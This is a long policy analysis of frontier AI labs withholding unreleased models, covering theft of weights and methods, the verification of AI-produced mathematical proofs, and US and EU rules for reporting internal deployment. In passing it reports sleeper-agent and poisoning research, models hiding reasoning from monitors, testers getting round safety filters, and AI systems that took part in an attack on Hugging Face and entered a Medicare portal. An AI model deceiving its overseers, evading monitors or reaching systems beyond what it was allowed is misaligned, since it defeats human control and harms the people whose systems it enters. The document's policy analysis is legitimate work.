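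The sixteen days between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were too short for OpenAI to have developed its model in response. When several companies are close to the same result, news of the first success gives the others little technical help, though it may make them hurry. An announcement should help most when the result surprises rivals who have the money and staff to follow it up, and GPT-3 is a fairly good example.

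### Why methods are more sensitive than scores

A rival that knows how a developer achieved a result can try to reproduce it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques that make models more efficient, more capable or easier to run. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that gained a year's worth of insights would need 2^(−12/8), or about 35%, of the computing power it needed before for the same performance.

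Stolen weights are useful immediately, but they give the thief only one model. A stolen insight can improve every later model the thief builds, provided the thief has enough chips, data and skilled engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some insights strategically more valuable than any single model.

Insights are also harder to guard. A company can limit how fast terabytes of weights leave a building, but someone may be able to explain an important idea in a phone call. Participants in a RAND workshop gave the example of the attention mechanism, a central part of the design behind today's language models. The experts rated several of the 44 attack methods in the report as feasible even for amateurs, including exploiting exposed passwords and learning secrets from former employees.

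Withholding a model also protects some of the methods used to build it, because users can learn about them from how the model behaves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer the idea of a reasoning model. But a subtle training trick may not show in a model's behavior.

Cottier's *Publication decisions for large language models* (2022) gives rough estimates of how much technical details save someone trying to reproduce a model like GPT-3. Knowing the hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, saves about 8% of the computing cost, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%. If OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI, a research collective whose members mostly worked part-time, might have finished its model two months sooner, and Meta might have saved two weeks. Better access to training data would have saved EleutherAI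 about four weeks.

The best-equipped companies gained least from such details because they already had their own versions. Cottier also doubted that published weights for models like GPT-3 helped leading developers much in building more advanced ones, since those weights became available only two years after GPT-3. But these estimates concern copies of a known kind of model, and Cottier accepted that code with a major improvement new even to the leading companies would have mattered much more.

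Test scores contain no comparable instructions, but publishing them carries some risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that outsiders might partly infer a model's design from benchmark results. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that figures on computing power use could reveal a company's research strategy. It suggests giving the public normalised or high-level figures and regulators the details. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it redacted parts of METR's assessment.

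### The case for telling almost nobody

The best argument for near-total secrecy is that a company can always disclose more later but can't take a disclosure back. Small disclosures also add up. Cottier uses "diffusion cascade" to describe how published results, tools and datasets gradually supply what people need to reproduce a closed model. A developer cannot know which piece a rival still needs. Cottier concludes that, without coordination among developers, the most a single company can do to slow this process is to hide even the model's existence.

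The argument for secrecy is stronger when the model can speed up AI research. If an announcement lets a rival reach the same capability six months sooner, as Cottier estimated for GPT-3, the developer could lose most of its lead, and the rival might use that capability with fewer safeguards.

However, a company can rarely achieve secrecy this complete. The highest level of protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe for insights includes on-site living quarters, travel restrictions and a ban on remote work. It would also bar people who know the secrets of one top project from working on another. The researchers think some of the strictest measures may require government help and would severely restrict how a company works.

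When secrecy is incomplete, insiders and competitors tend to learn of a model first. Cottier suspects that news of unpublished models sometimes reaches researchers at other companies. He found a press report from 11 months before OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E that seems to refer to the model or early work on it. People without contacts in the industry, including most of the public and many legislators, are the least likely to hear such news and also the least able to steal or reproduce a model.

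Secrecy does not stop others from making the same discovery. A senior member of OpenAI recalled that the company held back the GPT-3 paper for months, and that the wait was nerve-racking because another group might publish first. Hiding a model from outside experts can also leave security flaws undiscovered. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* reports that a METR employee found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems.

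Near-total secrecy is easiest to defend for a surprising new method, and for a limited time. Rivals and foreign intelligence services already expect a leading company to have a next model, so keeping its existence secret is much harder to defend.

### Dangers inside the company

A company's own staff still have access to a model when the company withholds it and keeps it secret. RAND puts disgruntled employees in the same class of threat as organised cybercrime groups. To guard against them, a company can let fewer people handle the weights and give the rest an interface that lets them use the model but not copy it. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

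An insider or intruder may also want to corrupt the model rather than steal it. Delaney and Acharya cite 2023 research in which as few as 100 "poisoned" training examples could manipulate a model's output. In 2024 other researchers built "sleeper agents", models that passed safety tests but misbehaved under particular conditions. A company that uses a corrupted model to train its successors could pass the flaw on to them without releasing the original.

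A model can also cause harm without help from an attacker. OpenAI's research prototype was withheld and secret when it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Better isolation and monitoring might have prevented the attack, and neither requires keeping the model secret.

### Ranking information by sensitivity

The table orders six kinds of information from least to most useful to an attacker or rival. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured usefulness on a common scale. Much also depends on how detailed the information is. For example, a company can say that it monitors a model without explaining how to evade the monitoring. Weights come last because a thief can use them immediately, but a rival with plenty of chips and engineers might prefer the methods.

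| Information | How disclosure helps an attacker | How disclosure helps a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the model | Slightly, by confirming a target; more if the developer is little known | Slightly, by showing that a result is possible; more if the result is a surprise |
| Test scores | Shows how valuable the model is, and in which fields | Sets a level to aim for and may give hints about the design |
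| Scale of internal use | Suggests how many people and machines have access | Shows where the developer puts its computing power and which uses pay off |
| Safeguards | Little from a summary; a great deal from details of monitoring or of defences around the weights | Little, apart from safety techniques it can adopt |
| Methods | Valuable to a thief who can train models or sell the information | Saves time and computing power on every later model |
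| Weights | Gives full use of the model, without the developer's restrictions | Gives the finished model at once and reveals some of the methods behind it |

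## What the public and scientists lose

Secrecy about a model mostly keeps information from people who could never steal or copy it. Many of them are making plans that depend on how good AI will soon be, and they judge this from the models they can use. An office worker tries a chatbot, a firm tests a model on its own paperwork before buying it, and a forecaster fits a trend line to the scores of released models.

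### Planning from public models

In a July 2025 post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that people at a leading AI company usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else.

Those months matter most for decisions that take effect quickly. Suppose internal models are always six months ahead of public ones. A school that sets its autumn coursework in June would benefit greatly from knowing about the internal model, because pupils will have something like it by Christmas. A student choosing a three-year degree would benefit much less. If models improve by 15 ECI points a year, public models will be 45 points above today's when she graduates, whether or not she knows about the internal one. Assuming that AI won't improve would be a bigger mistake than overlooking the internal model, which should change her plans mainly if it shows that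 progress has sped up.

Software defenders have some of the shortest deadlines. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, a hospital outside the partner programme had 16 days to prepare before OpenAI released a public model with similar hacking skill. If the hospital had acted on Fortune's report of the leak, it would have had 28 days. If Anthropic had announced the model when its staff began using it in February, the hospital would have had 54 to 81 days. Even without access to the model, it could have used that time to install overdue updates, take old machines off the internet and check its backups, though it could not have used the model to search its own software for unknown flaws. An earlier announcement would also have given attackers more notice, but most could have done little with it until they had a comparable model.

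Hidden gaps add to the delay between a new AI capability and a law that addresses it. If public models are six months behind the best internal model, and legislators take 18 months to pass a law based on what public models can do, the law takes effect two years after internal models reached those capabilities.

The gap can also leave voters unaware of a kind of risk. Mills reported that staff debated whether to train new models at all, but a voter whose chatbot only gets facts wrong has little reason to think that debate concerns her.

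### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters have underestimated AI in mathematics at least twice. In 2025, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, gave AI less than a 20% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad before the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. OpenAI announced a gold-level score in July, though this did not by itself settle the bet because the markets used slightly stricter criteria. A month before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that problems at this level were too difficult for AI to solve in real time.

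The second case concerns the Millennium problems, seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another by the end of 2026. On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

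Hidden models probably explain only a small part of these errors, because the results surprised people inside the companies too. Brown wrote that the olympiad model used recently developed techniques and that its score surprised even many OpenAI researchers. According to The Decoder, Tao and market traders seem to have assumed that a model would need special training on olympiad proofs, with expert feedback at every step. OpenAI had found a more general method. Even outsiders who had known about every OpenAI model a few months earlier might have made the same mistake.

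The model behind OpenAI's mathematical results in autumn 2026 did not begin training until 28 August, according to WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026). The finished model did not exist before then, so OpenAI's withholding it cannot explain errors in earlier forecasts. But the date may refer to a later stage of training, in which case staff could have had a less capable version earlier.

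A six-month hidden gap would account for about 2% of the error in a guess of 2050, which was 24 years too late. To move from 10% to 50%, the superforecasters would have needed evidence that was nine times as likely if a proof was coming as if it was not. News of an unreleased Claude that could do research mathematics would have helped, but probably not that much, because outsiders could already see a comparable ability in the results OpenAI published on 6 October. Roberts reports in *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* that these included a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the conjecture.

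Two misses are also weak evidence about forecasters in general, since people remember failed predictions, and events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. A hidden gap distorts forecasts most when a company has known about an ability for months, as OpenAI had with GPT-4 in the winter of 2022–23.

### Checking a proof without the model

Scientists rely on checking each other's work. When a result comes from a withheld model, they can often check the result but not how the model produced it.

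The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much outsiders can verify on their own. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, developed it with an internal version of Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, uses basic axioms of logic to check that a proof has no gaps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The check works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

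Lean cannot check whether the code states the right problem. People have to compare the code's statement with the original problem and confirm that the proof does not rely on unproven assumptions. Members of the Lean community and of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, did both within a day and certified the proof on 21 November. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

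The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims to have proved a generalised version. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the Clay Institute had still not decided in early December whether to award him the prize. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. No human, including Alpöge, yet fully understands the proof.

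OpenAI's result on another Millennium problem, Navier–Stokes, is less settled. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI claims to have proved that it can, by describing a vortex that tightens and spins faster without limit while the fluid's total energy stays finite. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that the company announced the result on a call with journalists on 8 September, before outsiders could examine it.

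Two weeks later, mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Then on 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean version does not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone who studies the paper is therefore not studying the proof the computer checked. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the Clay Institute has called the problem "apparently" solved and says experts must still examine the proof.

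The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October, which belong to 372 families of related results, have not all been checked to the same degree. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of them, one because of a sign error and two because they relied on the faulty argument, and revised 14 more. By late November about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest need expert readers, who are scarce. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London read 30 manuscripts in his field, thought seven of them relevant and found only one with a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

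Public models are not a reliable substitute for these readers. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about the results, called at least one prominent proof "a serious hallucination". This verdict is hard to interpret, because a weaker model may spot a false proof but may also fail to follow a correct one.

Outsiders cannot check an AI result if the company withholds the output as well as the model. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved part of a third Millennium problem by showing that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Hindustan Times, the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided whether it was correct.

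### Reproducing the method

A correct proof does not show how a model found it. To test that, another team would have to give the same model the same task and see whether it succeeded again.

Repeating the Navier–Stokes work would be expensive even with the model. OpenAI ran about 10,000 copies of its system for 88 hours, producing roughly 130 billion tokens, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. Repeating the Riemann work would require the model and perhaps also Alpöge, who worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards a promising approach. His announcement did not name the version of Claude he used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

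OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly all of the 722 papers came from a single prompt to a single copy of the model. If so, they should be easy to reproduce once outsiders have the model. Until then, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology advises people to treat the claim as "unverified". Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company did not publish its prompts or the computing time for each problem. It did say an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two of the most striking results, on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture, as exceptions to the usual procedure. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much computing those two results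 took.

Readers also can't tell from the published proofs alone how often the model failed. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 families stands for one solved problem, which is only roughly true, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. If it had solved the same 372 problems out of 400, its success rate would have been 93%, but the published proofs would be identical. OpenAI disclosed the approximate total but not which problems the model failed to solve. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish those problems.

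Once a model is released, outside researchers can properly test what a company says it can do. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. The company estimated that the tokens for all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at the price of its Sol model. Astra went on sale a month later, so a university department could afford to try the same problems. However, the released model may differ from the one that produced the results. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, found that the final version of OpenAI's o3 performed worse than the preview it had tested, according to The Decoder.

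Outsiders face the same difficulty with claims about a model's ability and safety, which they can test only by running the model. A checker can go through a whole proof, but a claim about ability concerns how the model performs on many tasks, and a claim about safety concerns everything it might do, including things nobody has tried.

Testing has limits even with access to a model. Suppose a model has 1,000 independent chances to misbehave and never does. If its true rate of misbehaviour were 0.3%, the chance of this result would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%, so the tester can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%. A model just under that rate could still misbehave nearly 3,000 times in a million tasks. Without access, outsiders cannot establish even this limit. They have only the examples the developer chose to publish, and selected examples, however many, do not show how often the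 model fails.

### Wasted effort and unequal access

Researchers can also waste time on problems that a hidden model has already solved. By 23 September OpenAI had announced that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, but it did not publish the results until 6 October. For about two weeks, mathematicians could not know whether the problems they were working on were still open.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel that OpenAI helped set up, asked mathematicians how companies should handle this situation and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that companies publish significant results as soon as possible, with the model's name, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks them to report how many comparable problems their models failed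 to solve. AGMAI would prefer companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use.

Unequal access could also affect careers. The Leiden Declaration, which hundreds of mathematicians have signed, warns that AI use may come to influence hiring and funding, which would disadvantage researchers who cannot or will not use the companies' tools. The Indian Express's *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* reports that the signatories also object to companies announcing results in press releases without the information needed to evaluate them.

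Mathematicians can recover part of the loss by working on what the models produce. In October 2026 a meeting of 32 mathematicians recommended that universities give credit for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) says that departments should place less value on being the first to prove something, especially if AI tools can do it with little work. These changes would help the people who explain such proofs, but would not give them access to the models.

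### Safety research on weaker models

Outside safety researchers lose more than mathematicians do when a model is withheld. A mathematician can learn from the model's proof without access to the model, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model deceives its users has to observe it.

Many researchers work on monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. Such a monitor may work well on a public model that writes down its plans but fail on an internal model that has learned to hide them. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects today's main methods of checking models' behaviour to become less reliable as perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, falls. He proposes that developers agree on limits they will not cross until they reach some milestone in understanding models, such as developing a successor to these monitors. Outside researchers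 could help develop a successor, but they could not test it on the withheld models, where developers need it most.

Outside researchers start studying a model late. Suppose a company's staff begin using a model that misbehaves in a new way, and the company releases it four months later. If an outside team then needs six months to study the misbehaviour, it publishes its results ten months after staff began using the model. By then the company may depend on that model's successor. If the company never releases the model, the team may not learn that the misbehaviour exists.

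This leaves insiders to settle questions they disagree on, such as whether anyone can find a way to control the most advanced models. Several of the employees who spoke to Mills fear that executives will put profits before safety. Outside researchers have less commercial interest in the answer, but they cannot run the experiments that might show who is right.

Public models are still useful for much of this work. Researchers can look inside models with downloadable weights, deliberately train them to misbehave, and try out new tests cheaply. Failures are more informative than successes, because a monitor that a weak model can fool is unlikely to catch a stronger one. Giving vetted researchers access to withheld models could fill part of the gap.

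### How much of the loss is avoidable

Most scientists don't need the strongest model. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), Meta says its Muse Spark model helped mathematicians solve five open problems, and they used it through an ordinary chat window. Alessandro Maria Masullo used no AI to write his 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which other mathematicians are still checking. A biologist who wants help with a literature search loses little if the best model stays private. This argument is weaker in fields where withheld models are producing the main results, and it doesn't apply to researchers who study frontier models.

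A company can also warn the public without releasing a model. When OpenAI announced its olympiad result, Brown wrote that "everyone gets to see where the frontier is", although nobody outside the company could use the model. A timely warning would have given the hospital in the earlier example most of what it needed. Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

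People may not believe such warnings, however, and they have some reason not to. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers that the keeper of a list of those problems had missed. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes the later results from OpenAI and Anthropic as an unusual form of marketing. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof the week Anthropic's shares began trading. Readers who dismiss every such announcement as advertising will underestimate the hidden models no matter how much their developers disclose.

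Other readers may infer too much. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the Riemann proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. According to Understanding AI, it is equally possible that the models' ability to solve such problems does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and that they would struggle to plan a wedding. Readers can rely on the Lean certificate to rule out a false claim about the proof, but not to determine which view of the model is right.

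## What governments are told about unreleased models

A developer that keeps a model from the public may still have to tell a government about it. In the United States, state laws impose this duty, and only California's was in force in December 2026. The European Union has its own rules, and companies also share some information with governments voluntarily.

How early a government learns about a model depends on what triggers the report. If the trigger is training, officials learn of the model before anyone knows what it will be able to do. If it is internal use, the developer has usually tested the model and can describe it. If it is release, a company can avoid reporting indefinitely by keeping the model in house. Incident reports can cover both released and unreleased models, but they arrive after something has gone wrong.

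### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later training as well as pretraining. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law does not require companies to report the training runs that bring them under it.

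When developers release a model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. Under the law, a model is deployed once any third party can use it, unless that access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A release to chosen partners, such as Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview, therefore seems to require a public report, but lending a model to METR for testing or using it only in house does not.

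Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment they make of *catastrophic risk* from using their own models internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

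This duty covers models that a company never plans to release, but the reports can contain little detail. They are about catastrophic risk, so a company does not have to list its unreleased models or give their test scores. A report might include only one line about a model that doubled the speed of the company's research if staff judged that the model could not cause a catastrophe.

Three months is also a long time between summaries. If Anthropic's models are improving by about 28 ECI points a year, as METR's estimate implies, its best model could gain 7 points in that time. A developer could start using a model internally and release it before the next summary was due if the lag between the two were only a month or so, as it appeared to outsiders for GPT-6 Astra.

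Developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The California Legislature defined four kinds of incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
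- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Under this definition, a company would not have to report the theft of its strongest model unless someone was hurt or a catastrophe followed. But a government would want to know about the theft before the thief used the model.

The public does not see the summaries of internal use, because the office must restrict them to staff who need to know and they are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the office will produce an annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. It may also pass individual incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The provision that allows this does not mention the internal-use summaries, so the legislators who could tighten the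 law may never see them.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer is therefore much like Milgrom's salesman, who can stay silent but cannot lie. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

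The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body, so California may learn less about a model that a company withholds for federal work.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's thresholds and definitions almost word for word. It requires the same internal-use summaries, but a developer that wants a different schedule needs the state's agreement.

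Developers must report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it has occurred. The office may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies.

Large developers must also file a statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a company could probably keep an unreleased model outside its scope by training and using the model elsewhere.

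Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its internal-use summaries and 72-hour deadline resemble New York's. The Act sets no separate start date for either, so both appear to begin when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration starts the same day, and the state will publish a list of registered developers.

The main novelty in Illinois's law is a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires one. The company must give auditors all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may require them to read it on its premises without taking notes. The auditors check whether the company follows the law and its own safety framework, which must cover internal use, but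 they do not have to test any model.

The company must publish the audit report within 30 days and may redact it. The state agency and the attorney general also receive a redacted copy, so the auditor may know more than the government. Auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that traditional auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may have no audit experience.

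An employee may be the only person able to tell a government that a company's summary is wrong. California and Illinois protect staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report serious dangers or violations. New York's Act has no such provision. California and Illinois also both require an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates for the employee, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents Illinois's channel as an advance on California. An engineer who merely uses an unreleased model is not covered by these protections and would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

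### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. However, the Act was written mainly for products, and it is uncertain whether its duties apply to a model that never becomes a product.

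Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the EU AI Act usually covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places "on the market". Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. This includes supplying the system for the company's own use. Staff normally connect an internal model to tools, data and computing systems, which makes it part of such a system.

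This reading is plausible but untested. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties. Recital 97 also exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Kwon and Casper's argument also concerns use inside the EU, but an American company may use its best model only in the United States.

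A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and to send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework. They must submit a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results only when they place it on the market. For models that stay internal, Kwon and Casper therefore expect regulators to see little more than the general framework. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well.

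After a model's release, officials may still learn about its internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that the detailed report must describe how the model has helped to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Serious incidents are reportable even if the model is never released. The Code's deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

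European fines are much larger than American ones. The maximum for a provider of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
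| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models at least partly in New York | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 operations |
| Regular reports that can cover unreleased models | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments of internal use, every three months or on the developer's own schedule | Same, every three months or on an agreed schedule | Same, every three months or on an agreed schedule | Safety framework, with updates; notice of models above the threshold |
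| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incidents also to the attorney general | European Commission's AI Office |
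| Registration of developers | No | Every two years | Every year | No, but notice of individual models |
| What the public sees | Safety framework and release reports | Safety framework and release reports | The same, plus redacted audits | Summaries at most |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
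| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Model duties in force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Does it reach models never meant for release? | Yes, through summaries and incident reports | Yes, if they are partly in New York | Yes, and through audits from 2028 | Probably, but untested |

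### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper published their analysis in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law. They found three weaknesses in the European and American rules.

One problem is that the laws' scope is unclear. California and New York expect a company to review its risk assessments before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally", but neither law defines extensive use. The test could be the number of staff who use the model, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. Illinois has since copied the phrase without defining it.

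The laws also rely on assessments at fixed points, although internal models can change every day. Customers want a stable version, but a company's own staff can keep retraining a model, connecting it to new tools and splitting it into variants. Kwon and Casper describe a model that passes an assessment in January and changes daily through February. By March it may be far more capable, even though no single change met the company's own criteria for a new disclosure. For example, 40 updates that each improved performance by 1% would together improve it by 49%.

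The last is a *lack of information*. A regulator has to know that a company has a model covered by the law before it can demand documents about the model, but those documents may be the only proof that the model exists. With a public model, users, researchers and journalists supply the first clue.

Kwon and Casper illustrate the problem with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and weights, but its ban on unapproved deployment would apply only when a model left the developer's custody. A company could break the rules with an internal model for years, and the department would not know what to ask for.

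Registration partly solves this problem, because New York and Illinois learn from it which companies to question. Regular summaries also help because companies must send them without being asked. Regulators already know who the leading developers are, so their difficulty is finding out about those developers' particular models. The summaries may not resolve this, since they omit the underlying test data and officials cannot independently check them.

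Kwon and Casper suggest two other triggers. A law could apply whenever a model does work the company relies on, has access to sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards. This would target the risky cases well, but regulators would have to trust the company's account of how it used the model. A law could instead apply once a company had used a certain amount of computing power to run the model internally. That would be easier to verify, but might miss a small dangerous model and cover a large harmless one.

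### Voluntary channels

Companies also let government experts test models by agreement. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. They also work with the UK's AI Security Institute. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* reports that both companies gave CAISI and the UK institute non-public versions of the filters that block harmful requests. The testers found several ways around the filters, and the companies used these findings to improve them.

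Testing of this kind gives officials better evidence than a written summary, but the agreements centre on release. A model that a company never plans to sell has no launch date to test before, so the company decides whether and when to offer access. The same limit may apply to President Trump's June 2026 executive order, which Latham & Watkins describe as creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

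Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Such controls could extend to models that never leave the company. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and an auditor's report to a company's board does not by itself inform the government.

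### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI systems gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

California's 15-day deadline probably did not apply. The access would count as a critical safety incident only if it caused deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, or if the system had also deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their 72-hour deadlines would probably not have applied either, even if their laws had been in force. Under the EU's Code, the access might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, which companies must report to the EU's AI Office within five days.

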